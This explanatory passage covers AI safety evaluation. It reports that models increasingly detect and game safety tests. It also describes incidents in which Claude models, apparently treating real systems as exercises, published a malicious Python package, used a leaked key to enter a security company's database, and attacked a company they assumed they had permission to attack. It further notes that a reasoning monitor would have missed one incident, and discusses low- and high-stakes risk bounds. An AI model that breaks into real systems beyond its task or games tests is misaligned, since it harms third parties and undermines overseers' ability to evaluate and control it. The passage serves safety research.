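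Other companies' models show the same trend. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognize tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), and it monitors models during training and internal use as well as testing them.

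### Reality mistaken for a test

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise.

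Anthropic revised this explanation in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the possible harm.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. Only about 1 per cent of the model's steps during the incident clearly acknowledged such evidence.

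Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding more signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went beyond the exercise just as often, in about 45 per cent. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

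What Mythos 5 wrote about its situation changed greatly, while its actions hardly changed. This casts some doubt on the argument from occasional mistakes, which assumes that a model acts when it believes the opportunity is real and holds back otherwise. Its stated belief may not have been its real one, as Anthropic's readings of its internal activity weakly suggest, or the belief may have had little influence on its actions. Either way, how often a model mentions being tested may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

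Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on a different condition. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

A low overall rate of failure can also hide a high rate under particular conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about 1.5 runs in 100 million. But very few of the transcripts combined a hacking task with an accidental internet connection and mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of this kind whose only solution lay out of bounds,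 Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time.

Even those figures are hard to interpret, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. An attack on a simulation harms nobody, but the same behavior is dangerous if the model sometimes mistakes a real system for a simulated one. If it made that mistake in one of every 10,000 real tasks and attacked each time, a million real tasks would include 100 attacks.

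A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic's new system for reviewing models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught the incident when Anthropic tested them on the transcripts.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, so these were not cases of a deceptive model waiting for an opportunity to act. They were still serious enough that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low".

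### Low and high stakes

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The model must also be unable to quickly corrupt its own training or take control from people. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreversible harm before anyone can respond.

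Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost and $k$ the number of decisions a model makes before the developer can retrain it on the results. Over $T$ decisions, Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a fully aligned model, to be at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T},$$

ignoring a constant factor. Suppose $\rho$ is $1 and $k$ is 100. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or one cent per decision. Over 10 billion, it is a tenth of a cent. The average loss shrinks because the developer keeps correcting the model on the situations it actually meets.

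An average-case claim suits a low-stakes setting, provided the developer measures it on real decisions and keeps it up to date. If a hundred actions in a billion are bad and each costs $100, the total loss is $10,000. If somebody notices the bad actions, even a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 can do no more than about $\rho k$ of damage before retraining begins to correct it.

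Retraining also needs a reward that correctly identifies bad decisions. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. The mathematical guarantee holds for simpler kinds of learning, but nobody has proved it for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

In a high-stakes setting, a repeated-use claim can suit a model that fails at a steady low rate, if the chance of even one catastrophe over its whole period of use is small enough. For a model that detects real opportunities to cause a catastrophe, or waits for a particular event, the developer needs a worst-case claim that the model will not take a catastrophic action in any situation it could meet. A bounded-attacker claim fits poorly because the model can fail without an outsider searching for a failing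 input.

Since nobody can yet prove that worst-case claim for a large language model, a developer may do better to limit the harm the model can do. The *Risk Report* also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Suppose a company lets a model approve payments of up to $1,000 each and can always stop it within 10,000 payments. The model can then misdirect at most $10 million, whatever triggers it. This is a worst-case claim about the payment system, which is much easier to check than the model. The claim fails if the model can change the limit, and it does not cover other harms, such as leaking customers' data.
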